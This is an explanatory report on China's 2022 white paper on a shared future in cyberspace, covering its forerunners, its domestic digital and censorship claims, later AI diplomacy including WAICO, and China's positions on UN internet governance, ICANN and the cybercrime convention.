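# China's 2022 White Paper "Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace"

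## Where the white paper came from, 2010 to November 2022

*Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* is a white paper that China's State Council Information Office (SCIO) published on 7 November 2022. It contains the Chinese government's account of its own internet, a record of its cooperation with other countries, and ten proposals for governing cyberspace worldwide. The title is a slogan that President Xi Jinping introduced in December 2015 as a name for a global internet order based on state sovereignty, shared security and shared development. Few of the white paper's ideas were new, and officials had already used much of its wording elsewhere.

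### The SCIO, the CAC and the basic terms

A Chinese white paper is an official statement of policy with no legal force. The SCIO publishes these papers in Chinese and foreign languages, usually with a press conference. The office presented one on global governance as recently as 17 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

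The SCIO is the public name of the Chinese Communist Party's Office of External Propaganda, as the Stanford researcher Charles Mok explained in *How China Governs Its Internet and Plans to Export Its Model* (2025). A white paper is therefore good evidence of what the Party wants people to hear, but much weaker evidence that the claims in it are true. The audience is partly domestic. The stated aim of the SCIO's first white paper on the internet, issued in 2010, was to show "the true situation" to Chinese citizens as well as to the international community. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in China, quoted that aim in *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010) and warned that the white paper's English version seemed to depart from the Chinese.

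By Mok's account, China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a unit under the SCIO, and took its present English name in 2014. It is both a state agency and the executive arm of a Party commission that Xi chairs. The CAC's origin in the SCIO helps explain why CAC officials presented the 2022 paper when the SCIO launched it.

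Cyber sovereignty, the central term in all these texts, is the principle that each state may choose its own internet rules and has an equal say in global ones. These are separate claims, which *Network Sovereignty* (2019), a think-tank paper on the website of the World Internet Conference, hosted by China in Wuzhen, calls a "right to independence" and a "right to equality". The first is less contentious. Even Dakota Cary, a severe critic of Chinese policy, grants in *Community watch* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council in Washington, that regulating what happens inside one's borders is close to what being a state means.

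The claim to an equal say leads to a dispute over who should write global rules. Under multilateral governance, states decide, usually through the United Nations. Under multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, both work this way. According to Mok, Chinese officials have long complained that such bodies favour Western interests and give governments only a consultative role. They prefer the UN or its telecommunications agency, the ITU. The *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that all parties contribute but governments lead, particularly on public policy and security. The SCIO's 2022 phrase, "multilateral and multiparty participation", is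 less explicit about this ranking and sounds like a compromise.

### The forerunners, 2010 to 2020

The claim that the internet within Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty, and that others should respect this, began as a couple of sentences in the security chapter of the June 2010 white paper. Fayette (2010), in *China's White Paper on the Internet and Internet Sovereignty*, noted at the time that the idea was new and that the press had paid it little attention.

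Four years later, the organisers of the first World Internet Conference (WIC) tried to get foreigners to endorse a broader version. The conference met in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, from 19 to 21 November 2014. At 11 p.m. on the second night, staff pushed a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under hotel room doors and gave participants until 8 the next morning to request changes, according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees' hotel room doors*. Many participants had already checked out. The second of the nine points called for respect for the "Internet sovereignty of all countries". Izumi Aizu, a civil-society participant, sent the organisers a written reservation, which Mueller (2014) circulated to an internet-governance mailing list in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*. Aizu accepted the conference theme and had enjoyed the open sessions,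 but objected first to how the draft had arrived. The participants never adopted the declaration; The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) preserves its text. Cary adds that many of those who balked came from member states of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security grouping friendly to China, which makes the failure look more like bad handling than a clash of principles.

The draft does contain an early form of the later slogan. Its opening paragraph describes the world as a "community of common destiny", in a sentence that matches Xi's message of congratulation to the same conference. The World Internet Conference's tenth-anniversary report, *A Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2025), quotes that message with "shared future" in place of "common destiny". Both translate the same Chinese phrase.

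Xi came to Wuzhen in person the next year. In his speech on 16 December 2015, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015), he set out four principles (cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, good order) and five proposals, on infrastructure, cultural exchange, the digital economy, security and governance. The 2010 sentences had been about China's territory, but Xi now claimed the same right for every country and added a right to take part in global governance on an equal footing. Neither the speech nor the conference's closing text, the World Internet Conference's *Wuzhen Initiative* (2015), needed anyone's signature. The organising committee issued the closing text in its own name after consulting an expert advisory committee.

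The foreign ministry published its strategy on 1 March 2017, with six goals and a nine-part plan of action. It also has four principles, but different ones: peace, sovereignty, shared governance and shared benefits. In it, the ministry committed to speeding up the building of a "cyber force" for national defence, a subject the 2022 white paper leaves out. The ministry also urged countries to reject "the Cold War mentality, zero-sum game and double standards" and not to use a technological lead against other countries' supply chains. The 2022 paper repeats both appeals with small changes. At the end of 2017, in a letter to the fourth WIC, Xi regrouped the programme under four joint efforts: developing the internet, keeping it secure, governing it and sharing the results.

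The white paper's exact title first appeared in 2019, on a longer concept document by the World Internet Conference's organising committee. *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2019) covers the background, principles, "path to realization" and governance framework of Xi's idea. Zhang (2019), in *World vision for internet cooperation key to WIC*, says it was published on 16 October, shortly before that year's conference. The SCIO's drafters evidently consulted it. The 2019 document calls for "accessible, affordable, and quality Internet services" for poor regions, and the 2022 paper calls for "accessible, affordable and useful" ones for developing countries.

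On 18 November 2020 the same committee issued a 20-point initiative, which China Daily (2021) reproduced in full. The points fall under four headings that follow Xi's 2017 letter. They are more practical than anything in the speech. For example, the committee asked for joint management of the internet's infrastructure resources and for companies not to install backdoors in their equipment.

On 12 July 2022 the organisers also turned the WIC into an international organisation with its headquarters in Beijing. China Daily lists six founders: the GSMA (the mobile operators' trade association), China's computer emergency response centre, its domain-name registry, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhijiang Lab.

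### Several documents, one title

By late 2022, then, readers could easily confuse texts of very different standing.

| Date | Issuer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Xi | Speech introducing the idea |
| October 2019 | World Internet Conference (organising committee) | Concept document, *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* |
| November 2020 | World Internet Conference (organising committee) | *Initiative on Jointly Building a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*, 20 points |
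| August 2021 | Chinese side at a China-Africa internet forum | An initiative with the same name as the 2020 one |
| November 2022 | State Council Information Office | White paper, with the same title as the 2019 document |
| 2025 | World Internet Conference | Anniversary report, *A Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* |

In the English version of the white paper, the State Council Information Office also calls the foreign ministry's 2017 strategy a "white paper", which adds to the confusion.

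Some accounts go further and refer to a 2015 white paper of this name, but there was none. Cary describes the 2022 text as one that Beijing has "reissued periodically since 2015", and writes in a note that the government republishes the 2015 document every few years with new statistics. For this, Cary cites the 2010 white paper, which has a different subject and title, and the 2022 one. The mistake may come from the 2019 concept document, though a conference committee issued it.

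Cary's remark is about a quarter right as a description of the content. The white paper repeats Xi's four principles in the same order and partly in the same sentences. The passage on good order, including the line that freedom is the purpose of order and order the guarantee of freedom, has barely changed. But the white paper also adds to the principles. Under openness and cooperation, Xi had quoted an old saying about mutual care. The 2022 version lists things China opposes, among them "politicizing" cybersecurity, dividing the internet and undermining other countries' technology supply chains. These complaints come from years of conflict with Washington over Chinese technology companies.

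Apart from the principles, the white paper has little in common with the speech. The speech is about two thousand words long in English and includes a few sentences of statistics on the Chinese internet. Most of the white paper consists of two long chapters on China's domestic record and its cooperation abroad. It also expands Xi's five proposals to ten, which draw more on the conference committee's 2020 list than on the speech. Nine of the ten have a recognisable counterpart among the committee's 20 points. The exception is respect for sovereignty, which the committee had mentioned only in passing and the SCIO put first.

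### The launch

The SCIO released the paper at a press conference in Beijing on 7 November 2022. The Party's 20th National Congress had closed on 22 October. That year's Wuzhen summit, the first since the WIC became an international organisation, opened on 9 November, and the white paper gave it an up-to-date official text.

Three CAC officials spoke, according to China Daily's *White paper explains country's vision for internet*. Cao Shumin, a deputy head of the agency, introduced the paper and argued that growing online threats required "more just, reasonable and effective" governance. Sun Weimin, head of the cybersecurity coordination bureau, described China's new laws and its emergency response system. Qi Xiaoxia, head of the international cooperation bureau, was asked whether tighter cybersecurity rules would hurt foreign companies in China. Qi said there was "no need to worry at all"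 and cited the more than one million foreign-funded enterprises operating there. Global Times' *White paper details China's wisdom in cyberspace governance* (2022) gives that figure as a cumulative total, so it is weak evidence of how companies felt about the newer rules.

Qi also called the white paper fundamentally different from the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a non-binding political statement that the United States, the European Union and several dozen other governments had launched in April 2022. Its signatories committed to a single, open and secure global internet, to human rights online, to refraining from government-imposed shutdowns, and to protecting the multistakeholder system. Global Times reported that Qi accused the declaration's sponsors of imposing their own standards, drawing ideological lines and forming "small circles". The complaint about exclusive groups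 concerns diplomacy, and both sides say they want one undivided internet. Their deeper difference is that the declaration gives priority to users' rights and the multistakeholder system, while the white paper gives priority to each state's right to choose its own model.

State media reports differed in emphasis. Xinhua's *China issues white paper on community with shared future in cyberspace* (2022), the release in the government's archive, is a mild summary of growth figures and aid to poor countries. CGTN's *China releases white paper on jointly building a cyberspace community* (2022) also included the warning about "cyber-hegemonism", the SCIO's word for using technological dominance to spy on or interfere in other countries.

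### The document in outline

The Chinese text has about 24,000 characters, by CGTN's count, in a preface, four chapters and a conclusion. The State Council Information Office sets out the theory in Chapter I. It presents the community in cyberspace as one part of Xi's wider "global community of shared future" and restates the four principles. It also divides the cyberspace community into communities of development, security, responsibility and shared interests, which roughly match the four joint efforts of 2017.

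Chapter II covers the internet inside China in seven parts, which range from the digital economy and public services through law, online content and clean-up campaigns to the regulation of platforms and cybersecurity. Chapter III covers China's work abroad: digital trade and infrastructure, security cooperation, participation in governance bodies, and help for developing countries. At the end of a passage on bilateral dialogue, it accuses the US government by name of cyber attacks and cyber theft, where the paper usually refers only to "certain countries". Chapter IV contains the ten proposals, each about a paragraph long, with no timetable or budget.

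## China's digital development and AI: the 2022 claims and what followed

Chapter II is the easiest part of the white paper to check because the SCIO included many figures. Most of them describe growth, which has continued by official counts. It is harder to assess a few very large numbers, whose meaning depends on a definition the SCIO left out, and its claims about online opinion, for which it gave no numbers.

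### The figures and their successors

Most of the later figures below come from the ten-year review that the World Internet Conference released in 2025. The e-commerce figure comes from *执大象而天下往* (2026), a commentary by 中国网信, the CAC's magazine. Like the White Paper's figures, these are all official or semi-official Chinese counts.

| Measure | 2022 white paper | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 1.05 billion (June 2022) | 1.123 billion (2025) |
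| Share of population online | 74.4 percent (June 2022) | 79.7 percent (2025) |
| 5G base stations | 1.85 million (2022) | 4.549 million (2025) |
| Active users of IPv6, the newer internet address system | 697 million (July 2022) | over 850 million (2025) |
| Cross-border e-commerce | 1.92 trillion yuan (all of 2021) | about 2.18 trillion yuan (January to September 2026) |

The 5G network more than doubled. The number of internet users grew much more slowly, by about 70 million in three years, as expected when three quarters of the population was already online. Cross-border e-commerce passed its 2021 total in the first nine months of 2026, but its growth rate fell from 18.6 percent to 4.4 percent.

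One of the best-known claims in the SCIO's 2022 white paper is that 98 percent of officially poor villages had access to fibre-optic services by the end of 2020. No later figure directly updates it, and there is little reason to produce one, because China declared its campaign against extreme poverty complete soon after that date. The nearest later claim, from the World Internet Conference, is that every county has gigabit connections and every township has 5G coverage. But a township contains many villages, and its coverage may not reach all of them. The original figure also counts villages that a cable reached, not households that paid for a connection.

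### What the 39.8 percent measures

According to the chapter's most quoted figure, China's digital economy totaled 45.5 trillion yuan in 2021, or 39.8 percent of GDP. The SCIO attributes the figure to unnamed "research agencies" and does not define "digital economy."

中国网信, citing an official report, says the core digital industries produced a little over 10.5 percent of GDP in 2025. This is almost three quarters lower than the share given above for four years earlier because the two figures measure different things, not because China's digital economy shrank.

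"Core digital industries" means roughly the businesses that make or supply digital technology, such as electronics, telecoms, software and internet services. The larger figure appears to add the output that digital technology generates in the rest of the economy. This reading fits the white paper's section on the digital economy, which covers irrigation and farm machinery and reports that large industrial firms had put 55.3 percent of their key processes under digital control. In Chapter I the SCIO also pairs "digital industrialization" with "industrial digital transformation", the usual official way of separating the technology sector from other sectors' use of technology. On the broad measure, a steelworks that installs digital controls adds to the digital economy, but estimators have to decide how much of its output to count.

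If 45.5 trillion yuan was 39.8 percent of GDP, then GDP was about 114 trillion. If the core industries had already reached 10.5 percent of GDP in 2021, they would have produced about 12 trillion yuan, and the other 33 trillion or so would have come from factories, farms, shops and other users of the technology. The core share was probably lower in 2021 than in 2025, which would make the gap wider.

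Neither measure is wrong. The broad one is a reasonable way to estimate how much of the economy depends on digital technology, but it is a poor guide to the size of China's technology sector. The SCIO's next claim, that China's digital economy has long ranked second in the world, means little unless the agencies measured other countries the same way.

The SCIO reports online retail sales of 10.8 trillion yuan in 2021, equal to 24.5 percent of all retail sales of consumer goods. This figure almost certainly covers only physical goods, because China's statistics bureau uses online sales of physical goods to calculate that percentage. Total online spending, which also includes services such as travel bookings, was higher.

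### Content control and platforms

Besides growth, the SCIO counts the Party's influence online as a success. The White Paper reports in its pages on online content that views supporting the Party and socialism resonate with users, and that the Party's voice is "becoming the strongest on the internet in China". It cites no survey or audience data. The claim would be hard to test in any case, because the authorities that measure the Party's popularity online also decide what other content may stay online.

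The main instrument the SCIO describes is a clean-up campaign called Operation "Qinglang" (roughly "clear and bright"). Its targets include pornography, gambling, fake and "vulgar" content, trolling and the excesses of celebrity fan groups, with a focus on live-streaming and short videos. Many governments act against some of these, but terms as broad as "vulgar" and "abnormal" let a regulator remove a great deal. The SCIO concludes that the campaign has contained online disorder but does not say how many posts or accounts were removed, although the chapter gives many other statistics.

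The CAC has since published such numbers, and Mok reports the 2024 figures. Officials summoned 11,159 websites and platforms for talks, warned or penalised 4,046, and ordered 10,946 illegal sites to close. In the "Clean Network 2024" campaign, they investigated more than 47,000 people for spreading rumours, suspended over 330,000 accounts and removed more than 2.52 million messages. The 2022 white paper mentions what looks like the same campaign, under the name "Clean Cyberspace", but only as a fight against crimes such as hacking, fraud and piracy.

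Mok sees the legal language around these measures as a way to legitimise censorship, and calls the system rule by law, in which the state uses law as a tool without being bound by it. The figures don't show how many of the rumours were harmful falsehoods and how many were true but unwelcome. But investigating 47,000 people for rumours in one year is policing speech on a large scale, and the SCIO's account of the campaign gives no indication of this.

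The SCIO lists practices by platform companies that regulators had investigated: forcing users to choose one platform over its rivals, using data to charge existing customers more, and blocking links. Competition authorities in other countries pursue similar complaints. The SCIO says that the Chinese authorities issued anti-monopoly guidelines and imposed penalties, but it doesn't name a company or an amount. The white paper's only sentences on regulating AI are on the same pages.

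### AI in the 2022 text

AI comes up in eleven passages of the white paper, none of them longer than a few lines. Grouped by use, they are:

- Industry and the wider economy. AI is one of several technologies that China is cultivating to transform "various economic and social sectors".
- Farming. Producers have begun to apply AI, along with 5G and big data, to agricultural production and management.
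- Media. AI is among the technologies that are changing online communication. This passage leads straight to the claim about the Party's voice.
- Regulation. China has improved its rules for AI, big data and cloud computing, and has taken legal action against "algorithm abuse" and the illegal processing of personal information.
- Ports. In Belt and Road countries, "smart ports" will use AI to speed up clearance and replace paper.
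- Cloud services. The SCIO claims "new breakthroughs" in cloud computing and AI, but the examples it gives are cloud services abroad and a shared database of microorganisms.
- Education. China and UNESCO supported a 2019 conference in Beijing on AI and education, which produced a joint statement called the Beijing Consensus, and held further forums in 2020 and 2021.
- Ethics. China took an active part in drafting UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.
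- Talks with Europe (two passages). Chinese officials discussed AI standards with the European Commission, and roundtables with Britain led to agreements in several fields, AI among them.
- Covid-19. China provided other countries with technology for AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment.

Nearly all of the White Paper's references to AI include it in a list of useful technologies. The harms the SCIO has in mind are those of the platform economy, such as unfair pricing and misuse of personal data. The paper does not discuss AI systems that escape their developers' control or help people build weapons. None of the ten proposals in Chapter IV names AI, and the closest reference is to "smart technologies" in the proposal on data.

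One sentence in the English version, which describes a transformation across the economy "from digitalization and network-based service to artificial intelligence", seems more ambitious, but probably only because of a clumsy translation. Chinese policy documents routinely use the three terms 数字化、网络化、智能化, the last of which means something like "making things intelligent". The series appears in *国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* (2024), the official report on China's digital development in 2023. In a published translation of the Central Committee General Office and State Council General Office's *Outline of the National Informatization Development Strategy* (2016), it reads "digitization, networking and smartification". The SCIO's own translators chose "digital, networking and intelligent technologies" in Chapter I. The sentence therefore most likely repeats a stock formula at least six years older than the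 white paper, and is weak evidence of a new turn towards AI.

Timing partly explains the omission. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 23 days after the white paper came out. China's foreign ministry also set out Beijing's views in a separate position paper on the ethical governance of AI that month.

### From a tool on a list to a subject of its own

Within two years, official descriptions of China's AI industry had changed. *国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* reported that Chinese large models had gone from a "war of a hundred models" among developers to a wide variety of applications. *谱写数智未来美好新篇章*, a Xinhua feature (Wang and Wei, 2026), reported that users around the world had downloaded China's open-source models more than 10 billion times by November 2026.

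China's domestic regulation also grew. The World Internet Conference lists rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also reports that, by the end of September 2025, companies had filed 682 algorithms for internet information services, 4,420 for "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video), and more than 800 large models and related applications with the authorities. The review describes filing as a way to understand how companies are using the technology. The counts are good evidence that the regulator knows what is on the market, but they don't measure how safely the systems behave.

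China's first major international text on AI after the white paper was the non-binding Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. It went well beyond the white paper on safety, calling for testing and assessment based on levels of risk and for AI to remain under human control. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding outcome document of the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, added practical steps, including assessing risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies.

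The SCIO's ten proposals did not include AI, but in the ten-year review of 2025 the World Internet Conference set out eight goals, the fifth of which is the security and development of AI. The review names monopoly, biased algorithms and unspecified "ethical risks" as dangers. It calls for international standards that cover a system's whole life, from algorithm design and model training to deployment and risk assessment. This is broader than anything in the 2022 text, since platform regulation mostly begins once a product has users. But the review does not specify what developers should test for or who could stop a model that failed. It also has less authority than a white paper because research institutes released it jointly.

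The State Council Information Office (SCIO) returned to the subject in June 2026 with *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. AI now has its own heading, while the internet shares one with the oceans and outer space. The SCIO lists the misuse of AI among new security risks and AI itself among the fields where global rules have gaps. It says AI governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics" but does not say where that line is. It is firmest on weapons, saying that states should keep them under human control at all times and avoid an AI arms race.

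The new white paper covers civilian AI in less detail than China's earlier texts. In it, the State Council Information Office's summary of the 2023 initiative mentions a people-centred approach, a central role for the UN and help for developing countries, but omits testing by level of risk. Most of the concrete work it reports is training: a UN General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, a plan to carry it out, and a series of workshops. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) finds that the white paper as a whole balances global ambitions with financial restraint. The AI passage fits that description, since it lists several initiatives but no sum of money.

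### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most tangible product of this diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and Xi took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

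Safety is among the organisation's stated aims. Xinhua reports that the agreement refers to ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, includes safe, ethical and trustworthy AI in its list of objectives. However, none of the three areas of planned work in CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) is specifically about safety. They are help for developing countries in building AI capacity; a platform to match countries' needs with available technology, including open-source projects; and support for the UN and fairer global governance.

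Members are also unlikely to face strict obligations. CCTV News reports that joining will not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development, and its account of the agreement mentions no duty to test models or report accidents. That may help explain why so many governments signed within a year of the proposal, since a treaty with inspections would have taken longer and attracted fewer of them. But WAICO, as its sponsors describe it, is mainly a development agency for AI, and any safety role will depend on what its members agree to later.

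WAICO is still at an early stage. Eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony, but the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. On 9 November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). China's legislature had just become the first to approve the agreement establishing WAICO, and Guo said Beijing would keep working to bring the organisation into operation.

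## Its positions on cyber and data governance, and what became of them

China could design WAICO, a new body, largely as it liked. Most institutions that govern the internet are older, and China has had to argue for changes to them. The SCIO set out those changes in Chapter IV of the 2022 white paper. By December 2026 the results were mixed. The UN had a permanent forum on cyber security and a cybercrime treaty, though few states had ratified the treaty. China had made almost no progress on the domain name system or on giving governments more power over internet policy.

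### The four principles

The SCIO puts cyber sovereignty first and derives it from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. On this principle, it says no country should seek "cyber hegemony", use the internet to interfere in another's internal affairs, or support online activities that endanger another's national security. But each government decides what endangers its own security. Every government would count an attack on a power grid, and some would also count a foreign news site or a tool for evading censorship.

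The other three principles depend on sovereignty, which Cary calls the cornerstone of the whole scheme. Under peace and security, the SCIO wants states to fight online crimes that include terrorism and money laundering but also obscenity and gambling, on which national laws differ widely. Openness and cooperation means cooperation between "different systems", so no country should have to change its politics to take part. Good order lets people speak online "in accordance with the law", which each state writes for itself.

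Cary accuses Beijing of hypocrisy over the other three principles. On peace and security, Cary points to China's long record of stealing foreign companies' intellectual property. Xi's 2015 speech treated commercial theft and spying on governments as equal wrongs. Cary reads this as an implicit bargain in which Washington would stop spying on governments and Beijing would stop stealing trade secrets, though neither would accept it. On openness, foreign technology companies have far less access to China's market than Chinese companies have to markets abroad. On good order, Cary cites a 2022 report from an institute at the Communication University of China, in which analysts classed the "Wuhan virus leak rumor" as online violence, alongside a case of a woman bullied to suicide.

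The white paper's claim that order guarantees freedom drew a similar response. Asia Society's *Determining the Future of the Internet* describes the claim as "conspicuously amenable to CCP rule". If freedom depends on order, whoever defines order also sets the limits of freedom. Democracies restrict speech by law too, so the claim is less strange than its critics suggest. The important difference is that citizens in China can't challenge the restrictions in an independent court.

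China set out its views most fully in *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*, its submission to the UN for the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. There it calls development "the primary and basic human right" and tells states not to interfere in other countries "under the excuse of protecting online human rights". It lists content that governments should prevent, including incitement to subversion and rumours that disturb the economic order. On trade, it says governments should not stretch the idea of national security to block foreign suppliers, and companies should choose technology on commercial grounds.

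This answers the human rights criticism more directly than the market criticism. A rule that companies may choose suppliers on commercial grounds would also protect Chinese buyers of foreign technology, as well as many foreign services that Chinese censors block. China offers no test for telling genuine security restrictions from abusive ones, so each government will probably judge its own to be genuine.

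### The ten proposals

In short form, the SCIO proposes:

1. respect for cyber sovereignty;
2. peace, security and stability in cyberspace;
3. an open and non-discriminatory digital economy, without "decoupling";
4. cooperation to protect critical information infrastructure;
5. secure and jointly managed core internet resources, such as domain names;
6. cooperation against cybercrime and cyberterrorism;
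7. data security, use and cross-border flow;
8. a fairer governance system with the UN at its centre;
9. a healthier online culture;
10. wider sharing of the internet's benefits.

Proposals 2 and 4 to 8 contain the positions on which governments have since negotiated, legislated or openly quarrelled.

### The UN as the main channel

The SCIO wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing cyberspace, with "multiparty participation" by companies, engineers, civil society and individuals. Governments make the decisions in this multiparty model, whereas at a multistakeholder body such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, an engineer from any country can draft a standard and help decide whether the group adopts it.

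China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put this more plainly in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), published in July. The ministry wants "the leading role of the government and participation of all stakeholders", and says private sector governance should not replace state governance. A Chinese delegate applied the idea at a UN meeting on cyber security that month. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the delegate suggested that countries keen to hear from NGOs without limits could meet them in another conference room.

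The usual objection to China's position is that governments need outside expertise, and Western countries are not alone in raising it. Oman's delegate told the same meeting that companies and researchers often have information about threats that governments lack. The Chinese delegate argued that global rules matter only if all countries can accept them. China's position also has a fair point behind it about representation, since a forum open to everyone favours people with the time and money to attend, while a poor country has the same vote as a rich one at the General Assembly.

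The UN's recent decisions have mostly gone against the white paper's position on internet governance. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states recognised the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting that anyone can join but that cannot make rules, as the main multistakeholder venue for discussing internet governance. In December 2025, the General Assembly reviewed twenty years of work since its World Summit on the Information Society. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, an account of the talks, says some governments wanted a separate governmental track in the IGF that could negotiate recommendations, but supporters of the existing model refused. The final text provides for a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, notes that the dialogue's effect will depend on how the forum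 carries it out.

The Assembly also made the IGF permanent. The G77 and China, a negotiating bloc of developing countries, complained that the text gave governments no enhanced role. CircleID counts 51 references to the multistakeholder approach in the new document's 127 paragraphs, against 22 in the 122 paragraphs agreed in 2005. The increase is a modest sign that supporters of that approach won the argument over wording. The procedure was closer to China's model, because governments negotiated the final text without letting anyone else in the room, even as a silent observer.

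The multistakeholder side could also no longer count on US support. The US government voted against a preparatory resolution in April 2025 and later signalled that it might force a vote on the final document. It held back after leading American technology organisations urged it to keep supporting the IGF. The next occasions for these arguments are a review of the Compact in 2027 and another full review in 2035, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*.

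### Domain names and ICANN

Every country has a two-letter top-level domain, such as .cn for China. When someone opens a .cn address, software called a resolver finds the servers that handle .cn by using the root zone, a master list of top-level domains that ICANN manages. If ICANN deleted .cn from this list, .cn websites would keep running, but most resolvers outside China could no longer find them once their stored copies of the .cn entry expired.

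ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California, so it is subject to US courts and sanctions law. The SCIO therefore asks for a guarantee that the bodies running the domain name system will not threaten any country's domain because of another country's "jurisdictional demands". It also wants the international community to manage core resources jointly and developing countries to have more say in ICANN.

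Events before the white paper give limited support to the fear that the United States would cut off a country's internet domain. In 2016 a US appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism seize Iran's domain to satisfy judgments against the Iranian government. Later that year, the US government gave up its contract to oversee ICANN's management of the root. When Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains in 2022, ICANN declined. But none of these decisions would stop the US Congress from passing a new law in a serious conflict with China, so a government planning for that conflict has some reason to want a firmer guarantee.

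If governments jointly controlled the root, as China proposes, political disputes could delay technical changes that are now routine. EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, reports that Chinese scholars invoke territory to limit a proposed norm protecting the "public core" of the internet from state interference. They argue that national law applies to cables and server farms because these stand in sovereign territory. By the same reasoning, US law applies to ICANN, which is on American soil. China's case for joint control therefore rests on its claim to an equal say in global rules, not on each state's right to govern its own territory.

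The demand has not been met. After the 2025 review, non-governmental bodies still run the domain name system from day to day, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not mention domain names in its July 2026 position paper. Meanwhile, the SCIO reports that China takes part in ICANN and the main technical bodies, and has begun building overseas nodes for its national domain across five continents. These nodes protect .cn against local failures but would not help if .cn disappeared from the root zone.

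### The cybercrime convention

Before the white paper, the main treaty on cybercrime was the 2001 Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe had drafted with the United States and a few other countries. China wanted a UN treaty instead. The SCIO called China "an active supporter and participant" in the negotiations, but *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) traces the original push to Russia. The SCIO also wanted a separate treaty on cyberterrorism, but no such treaty exists.

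The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Seventy-two states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. By 4 December 2026, 96 states had signed, including Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of the EU's members but not the United States, Propp reports. Only three states had ratified it. Two of them, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, did so in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and its Dutch-language version. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, which may be years away.

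Human rights groups object mainly to the UN cybercrime convention's reach. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of hacking and similar offences, and of any "serious crime", which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Governments decide which acts carry such sentences. Speakers at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #202 The UN Cybercrime Treaty and Transnational Repression* warned that this could draw states into prosecutions for acts that are legal at home. They cited Saudi Arabia, which already uses cybercrime and terrorism laws against activists. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warned that authorities could force people with technical knowledge to break security systems, according to Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime*.

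The treaty contains some safeguards. A state may refuse to help if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The Atlantic Council says negotiators weakened the human rights provisions considerably, and credits Australia, Canada, Colombia, the EU and others with saving what remained. An analysis on the law and security site Lawfare concludes that Russia failed to get "a squarely authoritarian convention". That seems right, but the safeguards help only when the government receiving a request wants to refuse, so they offer little to a dissident who has fled from one repressive state to another.

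The negotiators also left out the "dissemination of false information", an offence that China had proposed during the talks in Vienna, as The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'* reported. A UN committee now has a mandate to negotiate a supplementary protocol with additional offences, and the proposals China submitted in August 2026 include a version of this one. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. The proposals could also make advertising, payment and technical support companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

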